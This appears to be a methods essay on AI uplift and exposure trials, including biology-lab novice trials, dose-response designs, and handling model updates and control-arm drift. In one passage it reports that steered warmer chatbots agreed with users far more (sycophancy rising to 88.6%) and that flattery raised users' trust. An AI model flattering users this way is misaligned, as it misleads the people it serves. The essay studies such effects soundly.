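Detecting a doubling would therefore take more than four times as many people as Active Site had. At the 0.5% significance level that Kelly and colleagues recommend for new claims, it would take about 540 people per arm. Each participant could spend up to 156 hours in the laboratory, so trials of that size may be impractical.

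Whether the trial was too small depends on what size of effect matters. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute's paper on the companion survey, reports that forecasters associated a fivefold benefit in a future repeat of the study with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Active Site had more than enough participants to detect a fivefold benefit, and its results are strong evidence against one for these models and novices, but they provide much less evidence about a twofold benefit.

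Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies to better estimate the success rate in the control arm. This is sensible, but a pilot has to be quite large to help. If one of 20 people succeeds, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%.

### A smaller trial and a newer one

The Los Alamos pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues had only five people per arm. One arm could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Participants had two attempts at a three-day task in which they had to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein.

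| | Internet only | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the steps on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed the steps within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The threefold difference in the first row may be due to chance. If ChatGPT made no difference, random assignment would still produce a result at least this favourable to it 26% of the time. The researchers had defined success as finding the protein, and on that measure the arms differ by one person. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the figures don't show what people could do without that help.

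Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot was too small for significant results. They also argue that uplift studies in general should aim for detailed description instead of statistical power, because people and settings vary too much. Their observations support part of this argument. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT with voice and video repeatedly told volunteers to press red buttons on machines that had none. A developer can learn from that error even if only a few people encountered it. But description can't replace a comparison, because people without ChatGPT make mistakes too, and ten participants are too few to show which arm makes more. Hong and colleagues ran a large trial and also collected logs and transcripts, so researchers with enough money can do both.

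The Los Alamos team also recommends tasks that almost nobody in the control arm can complete, which leaves plenty of room for a benefit to show. Active Site's trial came close to this, but its core tasks were so hard that only nine people across both arms completed them. Few people should be able to do a good task without the model, but a substantial number should be able to do it with the model. Researchers may not know which tasks qualify until they run a pilot.

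Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger benefit in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a newer study in which novices worked only on a computer. Across eight sets of biology tasks, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with an expert comparison. However, the models often did better alone than with a novice. On one virology test, experts averaged 22%, novices with models 28%, and the latest models alone 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times.

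These results don't contradict Active Site's, because answering a question about an experiment correctly is different from doing the experiment. In Active Site's trial, participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any model. Someone who has never handled cells may learn more from watching another person do it than from reading even a correct description.

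## Testing whether more exposure has more effect

Active Site's trial compared people who had the models with people who didn't, so its main result can't show whether heavier use would have helped more. In medicine, the way an effect changes with the amount of treatment is called a dose-response relationship. To find it, researchers typically give different groups a placebo, a low dose, a medium dose or a high dose and compare the outcomes.

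A trial that compares several doses helps doctors choose one that works without doing unnecessary harm. It can also strengthen the case that the drug caused the effect. If a drug does nothing, two groups will come out in the expected order half the time, but four groups will do so only about once in 24 trials. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because the lowest dose may already have the full effect.

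### What counts as a dose

Exposure to a chatbot is much less well defined than a dose of a drug, where every milligram is the same and the doctor decides how many to prescribe.

| Dose | What the number leaves out |
|---|---|
| Minutes | Whether the person was reading, typing or making tea |
| Messages | Whether a message contained one question or ten |
| Sessions | How long they were and how far apart |
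| Strength of a trait, such as warmth | Other traits that change along with it |
| Training compute (the amount of calculation used to train the model) | The training data, later fine-tuning and tools |

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, measured exposure in minutes rather than messages because people who speak to a chatbot may ask one question at a time, while people who type may ask several at once. That was sensible for comparing voice with text, but minutes are also an imperfect measure because a fast reader takes in more in ten minutes than a slow one.

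Participants also partly determine their own dose, because what they get from 20 minutes with a chatbot depends on what they tell it.

### Assigned and self-chosen doses

It matters a lot whether researchers assign the dose or participants choose it. Suppose 200 people use a chatbot that has no effect on their success at a task. Half are weak at the task and succeed 20% of the time, and half are strong and succeed 60% of the time. The weak participants want more help, so 80 of them become heavy users, compared with 20 of the strong ones.

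| | Weak participants who succeed | Strong participants who succeed | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 16 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 28% |
| Light users | 4 of 20 | 48 of 80 | 52% |

Heavy users do 24 percentage points worse, even though the chatbot had no effect on them. The same pattern can hide a real benefit. If heavy use raised everyone's chances of success by 20 points, heavy users would succeed 48% of the time, still less than the 52% for light users. The bias can also make the chatbot look more helpful than it is, for example when the most motivated people both use it more and work harder.

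If researchers assigned heavy use at random, each group would have about 50 weak and 50 strong people, and both groups would succeed about 40% of the time. Comparing weak people with weak people and strong with strong would also give the right answer, but only because the example has a perfect measure of ability. Real studies use a questionnaire or a short test, which measures ability imperfectly.

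### Usage in Active Site's trial

Hong and colleagues checked whether heavier users in the model arm were more likely to succeed at cell culture. They measured use in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, averaged per session. Total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. The odds of success were 1.39 times as high for each additional standard deviation of use, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 2.73.

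The model arm's success rate was 68.8%. From that baseline, an odds ratio of 1.39 would mean about 75% success for someone whose use was one standard deviation higher, and the ends of the interval would mean about 61% and 86%.

In the sample, participants who used the models more performed somewhat better, though the difference could be due to chance. The researchers go too far when they write that these participants "did not perform better" and that this argues against a simple dose-response relationship. The interval is so wide that the true odds ratio would have to be about 2.6 for the analysis to have an 80% chance of finding a significant result. The analysis would probably have missed a true rise from 69% to 80%, so the result rules out little more than a very steep slope.

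Participants chose how much to use the models, so even a narrower interval wouldn't have shown whether more use causes more success. Across both arms, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning had 1.91 times the odds of success at cell culture. The true effect of use would be larger than the estimate of 1.39 if weaker reasoners relied on the models more, as in the example above, and smaller if the most motivated people did. Success may also have affected use, since someone whose cells keep dying has more to ask about. The analysis wasn't in the team's original plan, and the token count seems to include questions about the other tasks.

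The number of images that participants uploaded didn't predict success (odds ratio 0.95, interval 0.59 to 1.52), and 40% of the model arm never uploaded any. Hong and colleagues suggest that using a model well may take more skill at prompting than participants had. They may be right, but testing this would require giving more training to a randomly chosen group of participants. A future trial could test the effect of use itself by randomly assigning participants to either one hour with the models per session or all four hours.

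### The four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI

Readers can easily confuse what Fang and colleagues, at MIT and OpenAI, assigned with what they left to participants. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions. Each condition combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with a type of topic (open-ended, personal or non-personal). Apart from the five-minute request, participants decided how long to talk. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with a range from 1 to almost 28.

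In the March 2025 version of the paper, people who talked to the chatbot longer ended the month lonelier, socialised less with other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. The abstract correctly calls these correlations, but one heading uses the causal word "impacts" to describe the link between daily use and loneliness. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose relationship broke down in the second week might then feel lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more. Dependence and problematic use were first measured after a week of chatting, so adjusting for those scores may have removed part of any effect that had already occurred.

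Holding daily time constant weakens the comparison between modes, which otherwise looks safer because the researchers assigned the modes at random. The mode affected how long people talked, so adjusting for time undoes some of the randomisation. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, neutral-voice users 5.56 and engaging-voice users 6.16. With time held constant, both voices had slightly better results than text. On the five-point scale for emotional dependence, for example, the coefficients were −0.07 for the neutral voice and −0.11 for the engaging one.

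Suppose voice adds two minutes a day to everyone's use and has no effect on loneliness. If assigned to text, some people would type for four minutes a day and have a loneliness score of 2.0, while others would type for six and score 2.2. If assigned to voice, the first group would talk for six minutes and the second for eight, with the same scores. An analyst who compares people at six minutes would compare the less lonely voice users with the lonelier text users and conclude that voice reduces loneliness by 0.2 points. An intention-to-treat comparison of voice with text avoids this error.

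The researchers also found that the apparent advantages of voice shrank or reversed among people who talked longer, especially with the neutral voice. Because the researchers assigned the condition but participants chose how long to talk, this result is more a reason to run another trial than a finding about voice. That trial could assign people to talk for 5, 15 or 30 minutes a day.

Over the month, participants on average became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. No group went without a chatbot, so, as Fang and colleagues point out, holidays or the season could explain both changes.

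### Warmth as an assigned dose

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, assigned the dose themselves. They studied what happens when a chatbot behaves as if it wants a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming to have feelings or talking about its own life. They found a direction in the internal calculations of Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model, that corresponds to this behaviour. They add a multiple of that direction (a steering vector) while the model is running, and the multiplier is the dose. At 0 the model behaves as usual, at +1 it acts very eager to befriend the user, and at −1 it is formal and distant.

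The team first had 297 people rate and rank conversations at seven strengths from −1.5 to +1.5. The researchers compared statistical models in which strength had no effect, a linear effect or a quadratic effect. Perceived relationship-seeking rose linearly with strength, and the replies stayed about equally coherent between −1 and +1. The team dropped the two extreme strengths because they lowered the AI's benchmark scores more than the others did.

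The main trial had 2,028 UK adults, each assigned to one of five strengths (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1). They talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or UK politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. A separate study gave 1,506 people a single session at one of the same five strengths and contacted them again about a month later.

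The table shows the average difference between the two warmer versions and the two colder ones in the four-week trial, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference with the warmer versions |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |

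These averages don't show how the effects changed with dose. The researchers compared straight-line, quadratic and cubic models, and a curve fitted better for most of these outcomes. Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship peaked at 0.5, and people liked the warmest version less. The researchers compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. But belief that AI is actually conscious rose in a straight line, so the shape of the effect can differ between outcomes.

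After a month, the warmer versions had no detectable effect on emotional health. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which excludes all but very small average effects. This doesn't contradict the correlation Fang and colleagues found between longer use and loneliness, because Kirk and colleagues varied the model's warmth while everyone had roughly the same number of conversations.

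The evidence on the second dose, the number of sessions, is weaker because the researchers didn't randomise people between the single-session study and the four-week trial. The odds of people saying an optional goodbye to the model were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after one conversation. A single session with a warmer version had no significant effect on people's wish for AI companionship a month later (+1.3 points). But people in the four-week trial answered that question at their last session, while the others had gone a month without the model. The difference between the studies' results could be due to how many sessions people had or to how recent the last one was. A better design would randomise people to 1, 5 or 20 sessions and question everyone the same length of time after their last session.

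The model also agreed with users more as it got warmer, with sycophancy scores rising from 36.9% at a warmth level of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery alone made people trust an assistant more and want to use it again, so some of the apparent effect of warmth may come from agreement.

### Choosing levels and checking the delivered dose

The doses in a study should cover the range that people are likely to meet in real use, with differences large enough to notice. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, randomly assigned people to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for each of a chatbot's replies. The researchers based the 2- and 9-second waits on earlier research into when delays interrupt a conversation and when attention wanders. The 20-second wait was a stress test that matched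 the delays of some reasoning models. In three pilots with 80 people in all, participants found the waits tolerable and could tell them apart.

Extra levels reveal more about the shape of the curve but make its overall slope less precise. Suppose a team has 600 people, about half of whom will succeed at the task, and spaces the doses evenly. The margin of error on the difference between the lowest and highest dose, estimated with a straight line, depends on the number of levels:

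- Two levels with 300 people each: 8.0 points
- Three levels with 200 people each: 9.8 points
- Five levels with 120 people each: 11.3 points

Two levels of exposure are the best choice if the team is sure that the relationship is a straight line, but teams rarely are. A trial with only the lowest and highest levels would miss an effect that rose in between and fell back to zero at the highest.

People may not receive the dose that researchers assign. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, text users talked for less than the requested five minutes on average. Tan and colleagues logged the actual waits and excluded 63 of 309 people because their typical wait was more than 20% too long. Logging was a good idea, but excluding people after randomisation can bias the comparison. A one-second network delay breaks the 20% limit for a 2-second wait but not for a 9- or 20-second one, so the exclusions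 may have removed people with slow connections mainly from the 2-second group. It is safer to analyse everyone in the group they were assigned to and report the delivered dose alongside the result.

Participants can also change the dose by asking the model to behave differently. Kirk and colleagues simulated users who told the model mid-conversation to be friendlier or more like a tool. Strongly steered versions barely changed, while models given their personality through written instructions lost about four points on a ten-point scale. The unsteered version was also easy to sway, so the researchers were less sure of the dose at a steering strength of 0 than at the other strengths. They therefore compared the warmer versions with the colder ones in their main analysis.

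In the waiting experiment, every group used GPT-4o, but people rated its answers as less thoughtful after 2-second waits (5.76 out of 7) than after waits of 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11). Some thought the model was deliberating. If another trial compares a fast model with a slow one and people prefer the slow one's answers, the wait may be part of the reason.

### Testing for curves and thresholds

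The thoughtfulness ratings seem to rise and then level off. To test this, an analyst can draw a straight line between the ratings at 2 and 20 seconds, which gives 5.90 at 9 seconds. The actual rating was 0.19 points higher, but the margin of error on that gap is about 0.26. The true relationship could therefore be a straight line, a curve or a jump between 2 and 9 seconds, and distinguishing them would require testing more levels in that range.

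With enough levels, researchers can add a squared term to the straight line:

> effect = a + b × dose + c × dose²

If c is negative, the curve bends downwards and peaks at a dose of −b / (2c). Suppose 40% of people succeed with no access to a chatbot, 60% with one hour and 50% with two. The quadratic curve through these points has b = 35 and c = −15, so the best dose is about 1.2 hours. The best-fitting straight line rises by 5 percentage points per hour, which implies that more access is always better. For three hours, the line predicts 60% success and the curve predicts 10%, but neither prediction is very reliable because nobody tested three hours.

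A curve with three terms can pass exactly through any three averages, so a perfect fit to three levels is no evidence that the curve is right, but a fourth level provides a check. Researchers usually choose between a line and a curve with a likelihood ratio test, which checks whether the extra term improves the fit more than chance would, or with the Akaike information criterion, a score that penalises extra terms. Kirk and colleagues used both. Their highest point was at 0.5, but they tested nothing between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1, so the true peak could be on either side of 0.5.

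Thresholds are harder to find. If a chatbot helps only after 10 minutes of use, researchers need to test durations just below and just above 10 minutes to detect the jump. A smooth curve fitted to widely spaced durations will hide it. Thresholds can also differ between people. If half of them benefit only after 10 minutes and the other half only after 30, the average will rise in two steps. With many different thresholds, it will rise smoothly even though no individual improves gradually. Researchers should preregister the threshold they want to test. If they find one only after looking at the data, they should confirm it with new participants.

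### Fatigue and learning

More exposure takes more time, and people change over that time whether or not the model affects them. Suppose a chatbot arm improves from 40% to 55% over four sessions, while a control arm that does the same four sessions improves from 40% to 52%. Practice at the task then explains 12 of the 15 points. Without the control arm, the researchers would attribute all 15 points to the chatbot.

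People assigned to an hour with a chatbot may do worse than people assigned to 20 minutes simply because they are more tired. To avoid this, researchers can give everyone an hour of work and vary only how much of it includes the chatbot. If each person tries several doses, the order should be random. If the doses always increase, the highest one comes when people are most practised and most tired. Even with a random order, learning can carry over from one dose to the next.

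Novelty can also wear off. In the first session of the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to about 4 points because people had tired of the warm versions and got used to the cold ones. Developers who collect ratings after one conversation would overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot a month later.

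A trend over time can also have a cause other than accumulated exposure. Sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose by about 1.9 points per week, but Kirk and colleagues note that the last week, when participants were about to lose access, drove this rise. Some of it may be a reaction to the study ending. Stopping access after two weeks for some participants and after four for others would help separate this reaction from the effect of exposure.

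### Model size as the dose

Researchers can also randomly assign people to models of different sizes and treat training compute as the dose. Hackenburg and colleagues have used model scale this way to study persuasion, and Merali to study productivity. The slope across existing models might then help predict the effect of a model that doesn't exist yet.

Suppose a trial tests five models, each trained with ten times as much compute as the last, and they raise people's success rate by 4, 7, 7, 11 and 11 points. The best-fitting line rises by 1.8 points for each tenfold increase in compute, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 2.9. For a sixth model with ten times more compute again, the line predicts a gain of 13.4 points, but the 95% prediction interval runs from about 8 to 18. The trial gives good evidence that models trained with more compute helped more, but the sixth model could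 easily help less than the fifth.

Recruiting more people would make the estimate for each model more precise, but the trial would still have only five models, and models of the same size can differ for reasons unrelated to compute.

The slope also may not be an effect of compute. Randomly assigning participants to models lets researchers estimate each model's causal effect on success, but they can't randomly assign compute to models. Larger models tend to be newer and to have better data, more fine-tuning and more tools. If a developer makes the next model larger without those improvements, the gain may be smaller than the line predicts. If it improves the fine-tuning without adding compute, success may rise even though the line predicts no gain. Researchers can reduce this problem by testing models of different sizes that one developer trained in the same way, though the result may apply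 only to that family.

A straight line can also predict more improvement than is possible. If people already succeed 85% of the time without a model, no model can add more than 15 percentage points. In the example, the line passes that limit with the seventh model. On a task with several hard steps, larger models may instead add little to the completion rate until one can help with the last difficult step, and then the rate may jump.

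Kirk and colleagues' results on warmth show how extrapolation can fail. They had a language model score 100 AI models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 matched a steering strength of 0.28. People became less attached to a model at a strength of 1, although a line through the results up to 0.5 would have predicted even more attachment.

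## Using clinical-trial methods on models that are soon replaced

The effects of older models are poor predictors of a new model's effect, so researchers could run a new trial for each model. However, the developer may replace the model before the researchers have finished analysing the data. Drug companies also run trials for each new drug, but they test the same molecule for years and may then sell it for decades.

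Active Site's laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR's post about it. But models are soon overtaken. The research group Epoch AI combines benchmark results into a single capability index, and it finds that the median time a model stays at the top is about seven weeks.

| | Time |
|---|---|
| Developer's gap between finishing a model and planning its release | Days to a few weeks |
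| Median stay at the top of Epoch AI's index | About 7 weeks |
| Active Site's laboratory sessions | 8 weeks |
| From the last session to publication | About 6 months |
| Work by Active Site's team | More than a year |

Four new frontier models came out during the trial. The results appeared 34 weeks after the first session. At the typical pace, about five successive models would lead the index in that time.

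A clinic may keep using a model for a year after a better one comes out, and anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep using it indefinitely. The time a trial takes matters most when a developer has to decide whether to release its next model, because no trial of that model can finish before the decision.

### Which clinical methods carry over

The tablets in a drug trial stay the same from the first year to the second, but a chatbot's developer can change the model, system prompt, safety filters or tools at any time. Researchers can keep the chatbot fixed only if the developer cooperates or if they run an open model on their own machines.

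Drug developers test the same drug in phases, starting with small safety studies and working up to large comparative trials. Three consecutive four-month chatbot studies would take a year, and the leading model would change about seven times in that year, so good results in the first study would be weak evidence about the model in the third.

Much of what researchers learn about a study's design, such as whether the tasks are too hard and whether the scoring works, still applies when a newer model replaces the one tested. Kelly and colleagues recommend that abstracts state whether a trial is a proof of concept or a test of efficacy (benefit under favourable conditions), effectiveness (benefit in ordinary use) or implementation. A line of research can go through these stages even if each study uses a newer model.

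If a developer withdraws a chatbot version after one year, researchers can't study five years of its use, but they can still follow the same people as they move to newer versions. Kelly and colleagues list loss of skill, over-reliance and complacency among the possible harms of AI, and warn that some harms may appear only after long use or when people lose the tool. These harms probably depend more on the habit of using AI than on the version. A long study would measure the effect of having chatbots for several years, whichever versions were current.

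Chatbot use in the control arm is a bigger obstacle to long follow-up. If each month 5% of the people in that arm who have not yet used a chatbot start to use one, 46% will have started after a year. If they get the full benefit, a true effect of 10 percentage points will be measured as 5.4 points.

Using a stable control is the clinical-trial method that transfers least well to AI studies, because researchers can freeze a model but not everything else that people use. A placebo has the same ingredients every year, and the usual care for most diseases changes slowly. But the usual way of looking up a symptom changed quickly once search engines began to show AI-written answers.

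Regulators collect reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale, because trials are too small to reveal rare ones. This kind of surveillance after release also suits AI models. If a chatbot seriously misleads one user in 10,000, a trial arm of 500 people has only about a 5% chance of including such a case, but a million users will produce about 100. Developers can also search their logs for such cases and change a hosted model for all its users at once.

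A chatbot's logs stop when the user closes the app, so they rarely show whether she went to hospital. They also have no control arm, so if 100 users have a heart attack after the chatbot told them to rest, the developer can't tell from the logs how many would have stayed at home anyway. A report of harm is also of limited use unless it records which version of the model gave the advice.

### Interviews with people who run uplift studies

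Researchers often don't publish the practical problems they run into, so Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people and interviewed 16 of them about these problems in July and August 2025. All 16 had run an uplift study or were running one, though ten had worked on just one. Fourteen were at US institutions, and only one worked for an AI company.

The 16 studies discussed in the interviews ranged from fewer than 20 participants to almost 5,000, and six were about biology. Three will probably never be published, because of security or commercial secrecy, so the interviews describe experience that is hard to find elsewhere. But interviews with 16 people can't show how common a problem is. Two of the ten authors also worked on Active Site's trial, so they were studying their own field.

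Paskov and colleagues sorted the problems into nine challenges and rated how specific each is to language models. "Low" means that the usual remedies from other fields mostly work, "medium" that they are inadequate, and "high" that there is little or no precedent.

| Challenge | Specific to language models |
|---|---|
| The tasks cover only some routes to the outcome | Low |
| AI is built into the tools that a control arm would normally use | Medium |
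| The people of interest are hard to recruit | Low |
| Skill with AI varies and changes | Medium |
| The model changes during the study | High |
| People without the model use AI or get help from those who have it | Medium |
| Participants know whether they have the model | Medium |
| Secrecy limits what researchers can report | Low |
| Results may not apply to other models or later years | Low |

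Only changes to the model got the highest rating. Trials of surgery have a related problem because surgeons gradually improve with practice, but a model can be replaced overnight without notice.

### When the model changes during a trial

One interviewee had planned a study around a model that could run code and install software. The model then began to refuse more requests, and the team had no access to the earlier version. Other interviewees were unsure which version they were testing. A developer can change a model's system prompt, filters or tools without changing its name, and any of these changes can affect the results.

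If an update reaches every participant who has the model partway through a trial, the result averages the effects of the old and new versions. Suppose 200 people with a chatbot each do one task, half of them before the update and half after it. They succeed 50% of the time with the old version and 42% with the new one, while the control arm succeeds 40% of the time throughout. The measured effect will be 6 percentage points, which is correct for the whole period but not for the old version (10 points) or the new one (2 points).

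An update that reaches only some participants can cause a worse error. Suppose it reaches people who use the phone app but not those who use the website. With either version, the app users, who are younger, succeed 60% of the time and the website users succeed 40% of the time. A comparison of the two versions will then show an improvement of 20 percentage points, even though the update made no difference to either group.

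Paskov and colleagues consider it a threat to internal validity if the model changes for only some participants, while a change that affects everyone alike may leave validity intact. An intention-to-treat comparison is still fair after a partial change, but it measures the effect of an uncontrolled mixture of model versions, which another team couldn't reproduce.

Changes during a study can also affect the control arm. Kelly and colleagues give the example of a major release that tempts participants in that arm to try the new model at home.

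Researchers can look for unannounced changes by sending the model the same prompts every day. If it refuses 5 of 50 requests one day and 15 the next, something has probably changed, and they can repeat the prompts to check. They can then report the effect separately for the periods before and after that date. Kelly and colleagues recommend checking how sensitive the results are to such changes.

Hong and colleagues added new models during Active Site's trial. They gave the model arm access to GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18. Their paper calls these dates days 28 and 35, but August 7 was calendar day 43 of the trial, so the numbers seem to count the 39 laboratory sessions. GPT-5 was therefore available for about the last 12 sessions and Opus 4.1 for about the last five.

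Everyone in the model arm got the new models at the same time, so the comparison with the control arm is still fair. But the trial estimated the effect of access to whatever models three developers offered that summer, with participants free to switch between them, rather than the effect of GPT-5 or any other single model. OpenAI's models accounted for 41.7% of the tokens, Google's for 32.6% and Anthropic's for 25.7%.

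A trial that lets participants use all the leading chatbots, and switch to better ones as they come out, is useful if the worry is a novice who could do the same. It is less useful to a developer who wants to know whether its own model is safe to release, because a participant may have got a wrong answer from one company's model and the right one from another's.

The mix of available models also differed between tasks. The RNA measurement task opened at session 23, so GPT-5 was available for 12 of its 17 sessions (71%), compared with 31% of sessions over the whole trial. If the models had helped much more with RNA measurement than with cell culture, the reason might have been the newer model rather than the task.

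Comparing progress before and after GPT-5's release on August 7 wouldn't isolate the model's effect. By then, participants had also gained six weeks of practice, and those still working on a task were mostly people who had found it hard.

### When the control arm changes

If a developer tests one version of a model in spring and the next in autumn, the control arm may do better in the second trial because search engines have added AI features, someone has published a better guide, or people have become more skilled. This can also happen between two trials of the same version.

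| | Control arm | With the model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring, version 1 | 10% | 15% | 5 points |
| Autumn, version 2 | 15% | 20% | 5 points |

Each version adds 5 points to what people could do without it at the time. But if the developer saves money by comparing version 2 with the spring control arm, the effect appears to be 10 points. Pooling the two control arms doesn't solve the problem, because their average is 12.5%, so version 1 would seem to add 2.5 points and version 2 would seem to add 7.5.

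The equal differences don't prove that the two versions are equally good. Version 1 might also have scored 20% in autumn, or it might have scored only 16%. To find out, the developer would have to test version 1 again in autumn, alongside version 2.

If AI in search engines caused the whole rise in the control arm, the 10-point figure measures the effect of AI as a whole, which has doubled the success rate since spring. Version 2 is responsible for only part of that increase. Someone worried about misuse should care about the 20% success rate as much as the 5 points.

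Trials are often too small to show whether the control arm's success rate has changed since an earlier trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15%, a developer would need about 680 people in each trial's control arm. Active Site's trial established a rough baseline for what novices can do, which METR argues will make later trials easier to interpret. A later trial still needs its own control arm, because this baseline describes the summer of 2025 and is imprecise. So few people in the control arm completed the core tasks that the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%.

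### METR's studies of software developers

A control arm without AI may eventually become hard to recruit. The best evidence comes from METR's studies of programmers. The participants were professionals, with a median of ten years' experience in the second study, but lay people who come to rely on chatbots could also be reluctant to go without them.

The first study ran from February to June 2025 with 16 programmers, according to Fortune. They listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to save time, but tasks took 19% longer with it.

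In August 2025, METR started a second study with 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. By then, tools that write and test code largely by themselves had become common. METR (2026) reports these changes in the time per task when programmers could use AI.

| | Change in time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First study | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second study, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
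| Second study, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR doesn't trust the second set of results. More programmers than before refused to take part, because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason.

Some of the reluctance may have been about pay, which METR had cut from $150 to $50 an hour. Time was also harder to measure because programmers often worked on something else while an AI tool was running.

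A trial can greatly underestimate the benefit of AI if participants withhold the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40. The average saving is 26%. If she withholds 30 of the tasks on which AI helps most, the average for the rest is about 16%. Randomisation still gives a valid estimate for the tasks she submits, but not for her work as a whole.

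Some programmers were also less likely to finish tasks on which METR had not allowed AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the hard ones, AI would look less helpful than it was, just as a treatment looks less effective when weaker participants drop out of the control arm.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound and that AI saved more time in early 2026 than a year earlier. This is plausible, but it depends on programmers being able to tell which tasks AI would speed up, and in the first study they were wrong about this on average. METR calls its data very weak evidence about the size of the change.

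METR is considering several new designs. It could pay more and run shorter, more intensive experiments, which fewer people would refuse. It could choose the tasks itself, which would prevent programmers from holding tasks back but would make the work less realistic. Or it could assign each programmer to use AI for all tasks or for none. That would remove the temptation to select tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, and METR would need more programmers to get the same precision.

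In medicine, once a treatment becomes standard, researchers usually compare a new drug with that treatment rather than with a placebo. Evaluators can likewise let the control group use its normal AI tools and test what a new model adds. But this design gives no comparison with people using no AI, which a decision about misuse may require.

### Frozen versions, shared controls and staggered releases

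The most direct remedy for unannounced changes to a model is a promise from the developer to keep one version available and unchanged for the whole study. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also wanted clear version identifiers and, for sensitive models, access to saved versions in a secure setting. All of this depends on the developer's goodwill, which researchers don't need if they run an open model themselves, as Kirk and colleagues did with Llama 3.1 in their study of warmth.

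Even when researchers freeze a model, its web search may return new pages every day. Freezing the model also makes the results less representative of ordinary use, since the public gets the updates. A frozen version is most valuable as a reference. If researchers include the same old version in every trial, they can separate improvements in the models from improvements in the people using them.

A platform trial tests several treatments against a shared control arm, and treatments can join or leave while it runs. Three separate two-arm trials with 100 people per arm need 600 people, while a platform trial that tests the same three models at once needs 400. METR's post mentions a similar design, a "continuous" trial that keeps recruiting participants as new models come out.

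The saving is smaller when the models arrive one after another. Researchers should compare each model only with people who joined the control arm while that model was in the trial, as the spring and autumn example shows. If the three models don't overlap, the platform needs as many people as three separate trials, although it only has to be set up once.

This design suits short online tasks best. A team could add a new chatbot to a study of 20-minute health cases within days and recruit several hundred people to test it. To do the same with an eight-week laboratory course, the team would need a permanent laboratory and a steady supply of people with free time.

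Companies often stagger the release of a new product because they can't give it to everybody at once. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees saw this as a cheap opportunity to compare people who already have the new version with people still waiting for it. Such a study includes real users and needs little recruitment.

When a company releases a new version to some users before others, the order of release can bias comparisons between them. Suppose paying users get the new version first, and their success rate at some task rises from 70% to 75%. Over the same period, the rate for users who are still waiting rises from 50% to 52%. Comparing the two groups after the release gives a benefit of 23 points, but 20 of those points were there before it. Comparing the changes gives 3 points (5 minus 2), which is right only if both groups would have improved equally without the new version. Researchers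 wouldn't need this assumption if the company chose the order at random.

The waiting period may also be too short to show anything but immediate effects. And staggered release can't be used to find out whether a model is too dangerous to release, because some of the public already has it.

### Trials twice a year

Because developers can't run a long trial before every release, METR's post proposes a separate series of thorough trials, perhaps two a year, each testing several models. Between trials, developers would rely on benchmarks, which they can run on a new model in days, and the trials would show how far to trust those benchmarks. A researcher who helped run Active Site's trial wrote the post, which encourages readers to apply for jobs there. The proposal still deserves attention because it addresses the timing problem.

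Staffing is probably a bigger obstacle than money, since the post describes skilled people, especially those who can organise a trial, as scarcer. If each trial keeps a team busy for a year, running two a year requires at least two teams. The $1.9 million cost of a trial is comparable to that of two well-known biology benchmarks, which the post puts at $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Developers can rerun a benchmark on every new model, but it loses much of its value once models outperform the experts, which now often happens within months.

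The post also argues that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is easy. That is true if researchers add the model to the list participants can choose from, as Active Site did. Measuring the new model's own effect requires another arm, which at Active Site's scale means about 75 more people for eight weeks.

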